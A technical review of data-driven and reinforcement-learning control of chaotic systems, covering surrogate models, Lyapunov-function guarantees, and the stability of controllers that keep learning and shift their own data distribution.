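The chaos is mild. In *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models* (2022), Zeng, Linot and Graham report a Lyapunov time of about 20 time units, so λ is about 0.05 and an error takes about 92 time units to grow a hundredfold. They simulate the velocity at 64 points, but eight numbers are enough to describe the long-run motion of the uncontrolled flow.

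### Holding the flow at an unstable steady state

In *Control of chaotic systems by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bucci, Semeraro and colleagues placed four velocity sensors at equal distances around the ring and four actuators halfway between them. Each actuator pushes on a short stretch of fluid, and a neural network sets the strength of each push from the four readings. They trained the network with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a predecessor of TD3.

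At L = 22, the equation has three wavy steady states, E1, E2 and E3, all unstable. Bucci and colleagues trained a separate controller for each, rewarding it for reducing the distance between the flow and the target. When they started the flow at one steady state and switched on the controller for another, the flow reached the target in about 10 time units, or half a Lyapunov time. From ten random starts, the controller for E3 took about 15 time units in nine cases and about 40 in the other.

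Since all these paths converge to the same steady state, the controlled flow is not chaotic. The controller uses four readings, fewer than the eight numbers that describe the natural motion. It also holds the flow at E3, a state the uncontrolled flow approaches but never reaches.

Bucci and colleagues had to know the target in advance. Zeng and Graham (2021), in *Symmetry reduction for deep reinforcement learning active control of chaotic spatiotemporal dynamics*, instead rewarded low energy consumption, and their controller found a steady state by itself. It also worked despite noise in its readings and actions. Their training program uses the symmetry of the ring. A pattern shifted a quarter of the way around poses the same control problem, so the network does not have to relearn the solution for each position.

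In the 2022 version of this experiment, the reward is −(D + P), where

D = ⟨(∂²v/∂x²)²⟩ and P = ⟨(∂v/∂x)²⟩ + ⟨v·f⟩,

and the angle brackets mean an average over the ring. D is the rate at which the flow loses energy, and P is the rate at which it gains energy. If we multiply the equation by v and average over the ring, we find that the energy ½⟨v²⟩ changes at the rate P − D. In a steady state P therefore equals D, and the reward is −2D.

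The best state would be a fluid at rest, with D = 0, but the four actuators cannot keep it at rest. One of the two-hump waves crosses zero at the centre of every actuator. Each actuator pushes equally on both sides of its centre, where the wave has opposite signs, so its effects on the wave cancel and the wave keeps growing. This may be why the controller settles on a wavy state. That state is closely related to E1, because it turns into E1 when the actuators' average push is gradually reduced to zero.

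### Training on a surrogate

Zeng and colleagues trained their 2022 controller entirely on a learned surrogate for the true equation. To build the surrogate, they recorded the flow for 10,000 time units while the actuators pushed at random. An autoencoder, a network that passes data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them, learned to compress the 64 velocities into 12 numbers. A second network learned how fast these 12 numbers change for a given state and push. Together the two networks form the surrogate. The controller trained on it for 1,000 episodes of 100 time units each, in total ten times as long as the recording.

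The surrogate's forecasts followed the true flow for only 20 to 30 time units. Even so, the controller brought the true flow to the low-energy steady state from 15 new starting points, usually within about 150 time units, and kept it there, although the chaos returns when the control stops.

Such a short prediction horizon was enough because feedback corrects the surrogate's errors before they can build up much. The controller reads the true state every 0.25 time units, and in that time an error in the natural flow grows by only about 1% on average.

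The mild chaos should also make the return smoother. Per control step, λ is about 0.0125, only slightly above the threshold of 0.01005 for a discount factor of 0.99. Wang and colleagues' formula gives α = 0.8, compared with 0.063 for the walker. Halving the guaranteed bound on the change in return requires a perturbation about 2.4 times smaller, compared with 62,000 times smaller for the walker.

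### Changing the averages of a turbulent flow

Zeng and colleagues suspect that learned controllers will often find and hold steady states, even in real turbulence, because the flow changes slowly near such a state and little force is needed to keep it there. The newest work on turbulence mostly reports more modest results, such as a change in average lift or drag.

The largest changes come from flows that have separated from a surface. In *Discovering Flow Separation Control Strategies in 3D Wings via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Montalà, Font and colleagues (2025) simulated a wing tilted at 14 degrees, steep enough that the air breaks away from it and leaves a turbulent wake. The learned controller made the air follow the wing again. Lift rose by 79% and drag fell by 65%, so the lift-to-drag ratio became about five times as large.

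Friction is harder to reduce. In *Policy-DRIFT*, Mahajan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut it by 49% in a simulated channel, about 16% more than an earlier learned controller, while using 37 times less energy for the actuators. They describe this as close to the theoretical upper bound. But a completely smooth flow carrying the same volume would have about 74% less friction than the uncontrolled one, so the controlled flow was probably still turbulent. The channel is also an easy case, with a friction Reynolds number (the channel's half-height divided by the thickness of the layer where viscosity dominates) of only 180. In *Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026), a learned controller achieved a 6.7% reduction in a turbulent boundary layer at a friction Reynolds number of 1,196, compared with 2.3% for the best controller that ignored the sensors.

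Average drag alone can be misleading because the actuators also use energy. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* reports a larger drag reduction than the best earlier learned controllers for the same flow. But after the actuators' energy use is subtracted, the net energy saving is only comparable to that of opposition control, a much older method that blows or sucks fluid at the wall to counter the motion just above it.

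The reliability of such percentages also depends on the averaging time. If the drag fluctuates with standard deviation s and correlation time τ, an average over a time T has a typical error of about s√(2τ/T). The table shows the typical error of one average, and of the difference between two independent averages, when s is 10% of the mean drag.

| Averaging window | Error of one average | Error of a difference |
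|---|---|---|
| 20τ | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 200τ | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 2,000τ | 0.3% | 0.4% |

With the shortest window, the error would be as large as the difference between 6.7% and 2.3%, but a 65% reduction would still be obvious. A short window can also give the wrong average if the flow has two long-lived states. For example, if the air over a wing separates again once every 10,000τ, a window of 200τ will usually miss it, and the average will include only the attached flow.

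### Balloons that can only choose their wind

Some controllers cannot change the chaos. Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had trained a controller to keep stratospheric balloons within 50 kilometres of a station on the ground. The balloons have no engines, so the controller can only make them rise or sink, by letting air out or pumping it in, to search for a height where the wind blows in a useful direction.

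If W is the law that carries the wind w one step forward and x is the balloon's position, the loop is

w(t+1) = W(w(t)), x(t+1) = F(x(t), w(t), g(x(t), w(t), θ)).

The controller g does not appear in the first equation, so nothing the balloon does changes the wind's Lyapunov exponents. Likewise, the swimmers do not change the exponents of the double-gyre and ABC flows. But the balloon's distance from the station can be far more predictable than the wind. As long as the wind at some reachable height blows back towards the station, a good controller keeps the balloon within range, even though nobody can predict its exact path for long.

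### A small one-step error with the wrong attractor

A surrogate that forecasts the next step well can still have the wrong long-run behaviour. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, demonstrate this with the Lorenz equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − xz − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state settles onto an attractor, the set of states it keeps visiting in the long run. This attractor is shaped like the two wings of a butterfly. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per time unit.

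Park and colleagues trained neural networks on 10,000 points from a path. One network estimated the state's rate of change with an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points. But when they let it run by itself, it produced a path unlike almost any path of the true system, and the resulting distribution was wrong. Adding training data from outside the attractor did not fix this.

They also trained the networks to match the derivatives of the one-step map, which measure how a small change in the current state changes the next one. The table compares the two kinds of training for three types of network. The Wasserstein distance is between the true and learned distributions, and the last two columns give the errors in the three Lyapunov exponents and the average state.

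| Network | Training | Wasserstein distance | Error in exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | values only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | with derivatives | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | values only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | with derivatives | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier neural operator | values only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier neural operator | with derivatives | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

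The fully connected network trained on values alone misplaced the average state by more than the distance from the true average to the centre of one wing, which is about 12.5. Training on derivatives as well improved every entry, although the residual network's distribution was already fairly good without them.

A model can match a function's values closely and still get its derivatives wrong. If a model adds a ripple of 0.001·sin(1000x) to the true function, its values are never off by more than 0.001, but its slope is off by up to 1. Lyapunov exponents depend on slopes, so the ripple can change them substantially. In the Lorenz experiment, the network trained on values got the positive exponent roughly right but not the strongly negative one, whose true value is about −14.5. This negative exponent is the rate at which the state falls back onto the attractor. If a model gets that rate wrong,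 its errors may carry it away from the states it was trained on.

Park and colleagues' theory starts from a property called shadowing, which compares a map F with maps G whose values and derivatives are close enough to F's. F has this property if, for each path of F, every such G has a path that stays within a small distance δ of it forever, though the path of G may have to start from a slightly different state. Mathematicians have proved shadowing for uniformly hyperbolic systems, where every small displacement splits into parts that reliably grow and parts that reliably shrink. Park and colleagues assume that the system is uniformly hyperbolic and that the surrogate's errors in values and derivatives are small on average and never very large anywhere.

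Shadowing alone does not guarantee correct averages. The surrogate paths that follow typical true paths may themselves be atypical of the surrogate, like the pointer on the doubling dial that starts exactly at 0 and stays there. Most of the surrogate's other paths could then have different averages.

The theory also requires uniform hyperbolicity. Suppose the true system is the logistic map at m = 3.8 and the surrogate is the same map at m = 3.83. The surrogate's values are off by at most 0.0075 and its slopes by at most 0.03, yet it settles into a cycle of three states. Training on derivatives would hardly penalize the difference. The Lorenz system is not uniformly hyperbolic either, so the theory does not cover the good results in the table.

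Measurements of a real flow do not directly include derivatives. Researchers can calculate them from the equations or a suitable simulator, but with recordings alone they need another way to make the learned model's long-run behaviour correct.

### Matching the distribution or keeping the model bounded

Training on longer forecasts seems the obvious remedy, but in a chaotic system the gradients of the forecast error grow without limit as the forecast gets longer. Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DySLIM*, therefore add a penalty that compares distributions:

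training error = forecast error + c × distance(true distribution, surrogate's distribution),

where c sets the weight of the penalty. They take one set of states from the recordings and another from the surrogate. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a state from one set is on average as similar to states from the other set as to states from its own. The distance measures how far the sets depart from this. It does not require the surrogate to follow any particular path. The forecast error is still necessary, because a surrogate that never changes the state would preserve every distribution perfectly.

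On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a surrogate trained on gradually longer forecasts eventually blew up, with velocities growing towards infinity. Another, trained to recover from its own earlier errors, forecast well at first but drifted to a different attractor, where the waves were biased to the right. The penalty corrected the long-run behaviour in both cases. Schiff and colleagues also applied it to a two-dimensional flow with 4,096 variables. Because the penalty only makes a wrong distribution less likely, it cannot guarantee that the surrogate never blows up.

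Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2026) provide that guarantee in *ECO*. Their network learns an energy function along with the dynamics, and a final layer adjusts each prediction to satisfy the energy condition. This condition makes the surrogate dissipative, so it draws the state into a bounded region and keeps it there. The region is also an outer estimate of where the attractor lies. *ECO* reports stable long forecasts with correct statistics for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids.

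The guarantee covers only boundedness, and even a surrogate that brings every flow to rest is bounded, so correct statistics still depend on the training. Cheng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way*, identify a weakness in each approach. For the distribution penalty, the true distribution can be hard to estimate from an arbitrary set of recordings. An earlier bounded model pushed the state back whenever it left a ball of fixed size, which allowed inaccurate predictions when the ball was too large. ECO partly avoids this problem by learning the region. The two approaches could also be combined by adding the distribution penalty to a bounded surrogate.

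### When the controller leaves the recorded states

DySLIM and ECO both learn models of uncontrolled systems. Each controller gives the flow its own invariant distribution, so a surrogate can match the uncontrolled distribution perfectly and still be useless for designing a controller. Recordings of an uncontrolled flow don't show how the actuators affect it, and they may contain no states like those the controller will produce. For example, the natural flow never reaches the steady state E3, but Bucci and colleagues' controller holds the flow there.

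Random pushes help with both problems. Zeng and colleagues found that the natural flow fits into eight dimensions, but they needed 12 to accurately describe the flow under random pushes. They picture the set of natural states as a thin sheet that the pushes thicken. A surrogate trained only on the sheet would have to extrapolate to states off it. Their surrogate also reproduced the uncontrolled flow well, although its training data included very little of it.

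Even good data cannot rescue an unsuitable model. Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to the same recordings,

next state = A × state + B × push,

where A and B are matrices. On this surrogate, the controller quickly reduced the energy consumption. On the true equation, the same controller drove the flow into a state that consumed more energy than the uncontrolled flow does on average. A linear model cannot reproduce chaos, and the controller had learned to exploit motions that the real flow does not have. This danger is greater in control than in forecasting, because training searches for the states where the surrogate promises the highest reward, including those where it promises too much.

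Estimates that are accurate on recorded data can fail in a similar way. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) studies a neural network that estimates the flow from wall sensors for opposition control, and the instability that arises once the controller acts on those estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) trains controllers on recordings, so the choice of recorded states is equally important.

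For more complex flows, Zeng and colleagues suggest repeating the process by applying the new controller to the true flow, retraining the surrogate on the resulting data and then improving the controller. The new data correct the surrogate in the states the controller reaches, including where it predicts rewards that the true flow does not deliver. But the improved controller may take the flow to new states again, so one round may not be enough. In the 2022 experiment, the random pushes alone were sufficient.

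Fresh data can't separate the controller's effect from the system's own dynamics if the controller always responds to a given state in the same way. In the linear example x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u(t) = −0.5x(t), the deviation x shrinks to 0.7 of its previous value at every step. A system whose deviation shrinks at this rate by itself, with an actuator that does nothing, would produce exactly the same recordings. A surrogate that modelled the data this way would predict that switching the controller off is harmless, but the deviation would then grow by 20% at every step. Adding small random pushes to the controller's actions removes the ambiguity.

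Another option is to correct the surrogate's state while the controller is running. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) runs an approximate model beside the true Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, applies the same control inputs to both, and uses measurements to keep the model's state close to the system's. This limits the growth of forecast errors, much as regular readings let Zeng and colleagues' controller work despite an imperfect surrogate.

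### Replacing the Lorenz attractor

A controller can also change a system's long-term behavior so that the uncontrolled attractor no longer describes it. In *Reinforcement learning enabled control of chaotic dynamics*, a PPO controller holds the Lorenz system at its unstable steady states and cycles. In *Restoring Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vashishtha and Verma (2019) instead trained a controller to keep chaos going at parameters where it normally dies out after a while.

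A simple controller can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose that it adds a push u = −kx to the equation for dy/dt. The term 28x then becomes (28 − k)x, so the closed loop is another Lorenz system with a smaller coefficient. Its long-run behaviour for nearly all starts is well known:

| Strength k | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.3 | chaos |
| 3.3 to 3.9 | chaos or one of two steady states, depending on the start |
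| 3.9 to 27 | one of two steady states, depending on the start |
| above 27 | rest at x = y = z = 0 |

A stronger controller thus removes the chaos but at first leaves more than one possible long-run distribution. Every starting point leads to the same distribution only when k is above 27. Even without chaos, the response to k is not smooth everywhere. Just below k = 27, the distance of the two steady states from zero grows as √(27 − k), so the average of |x| has no derivative at k = 27.

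At k = 29 we can prove that the system comes to rest. Let V = x²/20 + y²/2 + z²/2, which is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. Differentiating V along a path gives

dV/dt = 29xy + uy − x² − y² − (8/3)z².

With u = −29x, the first two terms cancel and V, called a Lyapunov function, falls in every state except rest. The largest Lyapunov exponent drops from about 0.9 to −2.3. But x can reach almost 20 on the butterfly attractor, so the actuator must be able to supply a push of nearly 580. With a weaker actuator, the proof covers only starting states from which the required push never exceeds the actuator's limit.

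It is usually impossible to find such a function by hand for a neural controller. Hu, Liu and Wang train one network as the controller and another as its Lyapunov function in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (2026). They assume that the system's equations are sums of known terms with unknown coefficients, which they calculate from recordings. The Lorenz equations have this form, with the terms x, y, z, xz and xy. The recordings must vary enough to separate the effects of all the terms, so recordings of a system at rest would not be enough. They also build the actuator's limit into the controller.

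Training penalises both networks wherever V is not positive or does not fall. Between rounds, the program searches for states that break these conditions and adds them to the training data. A separate program then divides the region into small boxes and checks the conditions for every state in each box. If the check succeeds, every trajectory that starts inside a suitable level set of V moves towards the resting state. For the Lorenz system, if this level set enclosed the butterfly-shaped attractor, the controller would have replaced the whole attractor with a single point.

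The check cannot work very close to the resting state, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. Hu and colleagues instead use a linear approximation there, with a bound on how quickly the closed loop departs from it. They estimate this bound from the largest value in a dense sample of states. A larger value between the samples could invalidate the proof in that small region, so the guarantee is slightly less strict than for the function V we found by hand.

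## A controller that keeps learning on a noisy oscillator

The controllers described so far mostly stopped learning before they went to work. Some controllers continue to learn on the job, and the system's long-run distribution then shifts with every change in their parameters. A linear example shows how strongly it can shift. Let

x(t+1) = k·x(t) + w(t),

where the controller sets k, a number between −1 and 1, and the process noise w has mean zero and variance σ². If x has variance V at one step, it has variance k²V + σ² at the next. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

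V = σ²/(1 − k²), with derivative dV/dk = 2kσ²/(1 − k²)².

The table shows both for σ = 1, and the exact change in V when k increases by 0.01.

| k | Long-run variance | Derivative | Change when k rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 12.3 | 0.130 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 200 | 2.50 |

The variance has a derivative at every k below 1, so linear response holds up to the point where the loop becomes unstable. But a small change in k has 112 times as much effect on the variance at k = 0.95 as at k = 0.5. The derivative also predicts that effect less accurately at higher k. At k = 0.95 it predicts a change of 2.00, while the true change is 2.50.

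Raising k by a small amount dk adds 2kV·dk to the variance at the next step. That addition shrinks by a factor of k² per step, but the changed controller adds another at every step, so the total comes to 2kV·dk/(1 − k²). This is about ten times the one-step effect at k = 0.95 and 1.33 times at k = 0.5. A loop in which disturbances decay slowly is therefore more sensitive to changes in its controller, and its path is also easier to predict. Ten steps after an exact measurement, the forecast error has reached 64% of the long-run variance at k = 0.95, compared with 99% at k = 0.8.

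### Coupling the controller to the distribution

Galatolo and Lippi study a system that turns into this linear loop if its controller learns perfectly. They base it on the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a term proportional to the cube of the displacement. Their version has a single state variable:

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.15x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t),

with walls at −2 and 2 that reflect the state back. Despite the name, the uncontrolled state drifts away from zero instead of oscillating around it. The control is u = −0.25x − g(x, θ), where −0.25x is a fixed baseline and g is a learned compensator. The closed loop is therefore

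x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.15x(t)³ − g(x(t), θ) + w(t).

The compensator has to cancel the cubic term, which would leave the linear loop with k = 0.8. In the main example, the compensator is g(x, θ) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² + θ₃x³, so it cancels the term exactly when θ₀ = θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and θ₃ = 0.15. The loss at state x is half the squared error, ½(g(x, θ) − 0.15x³)².

Let μ(t) be the distribution of the state and G(μ, θ) the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, averaged over μ. The distribution and the parameters then evolve together:

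μ(t+1) = P_θ(t) μ(t),
θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·G(μ(t), θ(t)),

where η is the learning rate. The controller determines the next distribution, and the distribution determines the next controller.

The transfer operator P_θ is linear for a fixed θ, but the combined rule is nonlinear because the distribution affects the operator that later acts on it. Mathematicians call such a rule a self-consistent transfer operator. According to *Self consistent transfer operators*, they introduced these operators to describe large populations of systems in which each member responds to the average of all the others. Castorrini, Galatolo and Tanzi (2024), in *The differential of self-consistent transfer operators and the local convergence to equilibrium*, showed that the operator's derivative at an equilibrium can be used to prove that nearby distributions return to it exponentially fast, even if the members affect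 one another strongly. Galatolo and Lippi apply this approach to learning controllers, where a square matrix with one row per parameter is enough to determine stability.

### Reducing the equilibrium to one equation

The system and the learner are both at rest if the distribution μ is invariant under the controller (P_θ μ = μ) and the average loss gradient over μ is zero (G(μ, θ) = 0).

Solving for μ directly would mean finding a whole function. But if every fixed controller has exactly one invariant distribution μ_θ, we can substitute it into the second condition:

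Ḡ(θ) = G(μ_θ, θ) = 0.

This system has one equation for each parameter, four in the example. Each solution corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. The learning rate does not appear in the equations, so it affects only whether the learner reaches an equilibrium and how fast.

Suppose that the compensator has only the linear term, g = θ₁x. The gradient in state x is (θ₁x − 0.15x³)x, so

Ḡ(θ₁) = θ₁m₂ − 0.15m₄,

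where m₂ and m₄ are the long-run averages of x² and x⁴. At equilibrium θ₁ = 0.15m₄/m₂. This is not yet a solution, because m₂ and m₄ themselves depend on θ₁.

With one parameter, a solution exists if Ḡ is continuous and is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other. The Brouwer degree extends this argument to several parameters. It is a whole number that depends only on the values of Ḡ on the boundary of a region, and if it is not zero, the region contains at least one solution. The degree is nonzero if, for example, Ḡ points outward everywhere on the surface of a ball, so that learning pushes θ back inside. This holds however many local minima the loss has within the ball.

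Galatolo and Lippi satisfy this condition by adding a penalty of (c/2)|θ|² to the loss. For c = 0.001, their formula guarantees an equilibrium within about 11,000 of zero. The equilibrium they computed numerically is 0.12 from zero, so the theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but gives little information about where it is.

### Direct and indirect effects of a parameter change

Whether the learner returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance depends on the derivative of Ḡ. Galatolo and Lippi split this derivative into two parts:

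J = H + C·R·B.

H is the direct effect, the change in the average gradient if the distribution stayed the same. CRB is the indirect effect, which comes from the shift in the distribution. B is the change in the distribution after one step, R adds up the changes at all later steps, and C converts the total into a change in the average gradient. In the linear example, B corresponds to 2kV and R to 1/(1 − k²).

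For the compensator with only a linear term, differentiating Ḡ gives

J = m₂ + (θ₁m₂′ − 0.15m₄′),

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to θ₁. The first m₂ is the direct effect and the bracket is the indirect one. If J is positive and θ₁ is slightly too large, the average gradient is positive and learning reduces θ₁. If J is negative, learning moves θ₁ further away.

With several parameters, the condition is that every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. If the invariant distribution also attracts nearby distributions exponentially fast, both the distribution and the parameters converge to the equilibrium for every sufficiently small learning rate η. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue j is multiplied by about 1 − ηj at each step, so it takes about 1/(ηj) steps to relax. Linear response is useful in practice because a designer who ignores the indirect effect may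 misjudge both the speed and the stability of learning.

To measure the indirect effect, Galatolo and Lippi removed the x³ term from the compensator, so that it could no longer cancel the cubic force exactly, and set σ = 0.24. The equilibrium then has θ₁ = 0.112, m₂ = 0.150, m₂′ = −1.131 and m₄′ = −2.281. The indirect effect, −0.127 + 0.342 = 0.215, is larger than the direct effect, 0.150. The table shows the relaxation times at η = 0.05.

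| Error in | Eigenvalue, direct effect only | Eigenvalue, both effects | Steps, direct effect only | Steps, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.150 | 0.365 | 133 | 54 |
| slowest combination of θ₀ and θ₂ | 0.087 | 0.235 | 228 | 85 |

Simulated errors shrank at the rates predicted from both effects. Galatolo and Lippi also recomputed the invariant distribution for slightly different parameters and estimated J from the differences. This estimate matched the formula to within about 0.00000001, but leaving out the indirect effect produced an error of 0.65.

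The indirect effect speeds up learning here because a larger θ₁ holds the state closer to zero. This lowers both m₂ and m₄, but m₄ falls 2.7 times as fast in relative terms. The term 0.15m₄ pulls θ₁ upward, so the pull weakens as θ₁ grows. In another system the indirect effect could have the opposite sign and slow learning or make it unstable.

When the compensator includes the x³ term and has no penalty, the indirect effect vanishes at equilibrium. The loss is then zero in every state, so it does not matter how often each state occurs.

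### How noise makes the proof possible and learning faster

The theory assumes that every fixed controller has exactly one invariant distribution and that this distribution has a derivative with respect to θ. In the example, noise ensures both because, as in the logistic map, it can move the state anywhere and it smooths the effect of a small change in the controller. Without noise, linear response can fail.

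The proven bounds are extremely weak, however. At σ = 0.18, the guaranteed reduction in the distance to the invariant distribution is less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ per step, whereas the numerical calculation gives a reduction of about a fifth. The theorem that rules out a second equilibrium in a large region relies on the weak bound, so at this noise level it would require a penalty weight c above 10¹⁵⁰. Galatolo and Lippi acknowledge that the bound may be very conservative. They prove a more useful result for small penalties, that exactly one equilibrium exists close to the perfect parameters and that it is stable.

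In a simulation of 100,000 copies of the system that shared one controller, with σ = 0.18 and η = 0.1, the error in the parameters fell exponentially to about 0.0003 when there was no penalty. With a penalty (c = 0.001), the cubic coefficient settled at 0.124 instead of 0.15. The total shift was 0.027, compared with 0.036 predicted by the first-order formula. The slowest error took about 2,300 steps to relax.

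Less noise makes learning much slower. The smallest eigenvalue of H is about 129σ⁶, so halving the noise increases the relaxation time 64-fold. At σ = 0.10 the relaxation time was 78,000 steps, and after 40,000 steps the cubic coefficient had only reached 0.054. A typical state at this noise level is about 0.17 away from zero, where the cubic term is 0.0007. Because the controller holds the state near zero, it gets too little data to learn how the system behaves further out.

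Raising the learning rate η makes the slowest error relax faster, but if η exceeds about 2, errors in the constant term θ₀ grow. The largest eigenvalue, which belongs mainly to θ₀, is about 1, so each step multiplies an error in θ₀ by about 1 − η. Even at η = 2, the slowest error at σ = 0.10 would take about 3,900 steps to relax, unless different combinations of parameters had different learning rates.

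Galatolo and Lippi explored this limit with σ = 0.05:

- At η = 1.85, the error in θ₀ changes sign at every step and shrinks by 15%.
- Between η = 2 and about 2.19, the alternation grows at first but then settles into a cycle of two steps. The parameters stay 0.10 to 0.31 away from their perfect values, and the state remains near zero.
- Above about 2.19, θ₁ falls below −0.2. The slope of the closed loop at zero, 0.8 − θ₁, then exceeds 1, and the state spreads over the whole range from −2 to 2.

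Learning thus becomes unstable before the system does. An engineer who watched only the state could easily miss the first warning.

### Training in one loop and working in another

A controller may also train under one distribution and then produce a different one. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, distinguishes three errors that can follow:

- The *identification error* arises while engineers record the training data. An unstable machine needs a baseline controller during the recording, and that controller reacts to earlier disturbances. The network may therefore mistake effects of noise for properties of the machine.
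- The *action error* arises when the trained network starts to act and moves the machine into states that were rare or absent in the data.
- The *tracking error* remains if the network keeps learning, because the best parameters change as the machine visits new states.

Lippi tested this on the same cubic system, with limits at ±5 instead of reflecting walls. He first trained a network with eight hidden units on 150 samples in which the state followed a sine wave of amplitude 0.3. The cubic term is at most 0.004 at that amplitude, well below the noise of 0.025, so the data contained almost no information about it. The network then had to help the system follow a much larger wave.

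When Lippi froze the network after training, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the mean squared tracking error in the other 36.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.204 |
| Frozen network | 0.122 |
| Network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Network that keeps learning, rate too low | 0.71 |
| Network that keeps learning, high rate and no limit on step size | 19.3 |

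The frozen network looks better than the baseline here only because the average excludes its failures. Lippi's analysis predicts a bounded shift for small parameter errors, but its linear approximation fails once the state is large enough for the cubic term to dominate.

A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts the coefficients of a fixed formula, had an error of 0.0062. Continued learning therefore seems to matter more in this task than using a neural network. Lippi also tried a training method designed to remove the identification error. When the network trained this way was frozen, the tracking error was still 0.212, so better identification did not prevent the action error.

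Galatolo and Lippi define the action error as the difference P_θ μ − μ for the trained parameters θ and the training distribution μ. It is zero if the training distribution is also invariant in use. To show how the error can arise, they trained the compensator with a stronger baseline of −0.80x at σ = 0.10, then used it with the usual −0.25x. The learning rule adjusted the compensator to cancel any departure from 0.8x, so under the stronger baseline it drove the linear coefficient towards −0.55, which would add back the missing 0.55x. Training moved the coefficient only from −0.45 to −0.46.

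With the weaker baseline, this extra push was harmful. The slope of the loop at zero became 1.26, and the state moved away from zero and gathered around −1.42 and 1.42. Its standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 1.41, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions was almost 1, its maximum. Raising the noise to 0.18 without changing the baseline only widened the original distribution, to a standard deviation of 0.25. The distribution did not split when the compensator trained and ran with the same baseline.

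The noise guarantees that the split distribution is still the only invariant one. But a single copy of the system may stay on one side of zero for a very long time, so an average from one recording could be misleading.

Galatolo and Lippi then let the compensator resume learning, with σ = 0.18. The wide distribution made the data far more informative, and the smallest eigenvalue of H was about 1,500 times as large as in training. After 6,000 steps the state was back in a single cluster around zero. The linear coefficient had recovered to −0.04, which was enough to stabilise the loop, but the cubic coefficient had moved further from 0.15, rising from 0.279 to 0.313. Correct behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are correct, and a change of task or noise level could expose the error.

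### From the whole distribution to one machine

The theorem assumes that each update uses the average gradient over the whole distribution, but a single machine is in only one state at a time. Galatolo and Lippi estimate the typical parameter error from sampling as

σ√(pη/2N),

where p is the number of parameters and N the number of copies that share the controller. With p = 4, σ = 0.18, η = 0.1 and N = 100,000, this gives 0.00025, close to the 0.0003 in the simulation. For a single machine it gives 0.08, more than half of the coefficient of 0.15 that the controller is trying to learn. Dividing the learning rate by 100 would reduce the error to 0.008, but the slowest relaxation time would rise from 2,300 steps to 230,000.

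The guarantee also holds only for starting points near the equilibrium and sufficiently small learning rates, with no practical estimate of how near or how small these must be. The recovery from the split distribution started far from the equilibrium, so only the simulation supports it.

The proven example trains only the coefficients of fixed functions of x. In an ordinary neural network, training also changes the functions, so the penalty on large parameters no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Several equilibria can also represent the same controller, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the output.

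Galatolo and Lippi simulated such a network with 25 parameters at σ = 0.10, and its tracking loss fell to 0.005, the level set by the noise. This low loss is weak evidence that the network learned the cubic term. At that noise level, the cubic term is so small near zero that a compensator with no output would have a loss within 0.1% of that value.

### Predictions that change their own data

Prediction models can have the same circularity. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when the model with parameters θ is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on D(θ), the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

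Galatolo and Lippi's equilibrium closely resembles that of Perdomo and colleagues, since its average gradient is zero on the distribution that the controller produces. The main difference is that a physical system takes time to reach its new distribution, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume that D(θ) appears as soon as the model is in use.

A stable model need not be the best one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model estimates the probability of heads as ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.25θ)X, which depends partly on the prediction. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ, so θ converges to 0.267. For X = 1, the predicted and true probabilities are then both 0.767, and the mean squared error is 0.179.

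But θ = 0.4 gives a lower error of 0.170. The model then predicts 0.9 for X = 1, while the true probability is 0.8. This prediction is too high, but it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Retraining does not find this model because retraining treats the data as fixed. A controller at Galatolo and Lippi's equilibrium can likewise miss improvements that would come from shifting its own distribution.

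Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε is the largest Wasserstein distance by which the data distribution can shift per unit change in θ. The loss must curve upward in θ by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with θ and with the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The stable model is also close to the best one if ε is small.

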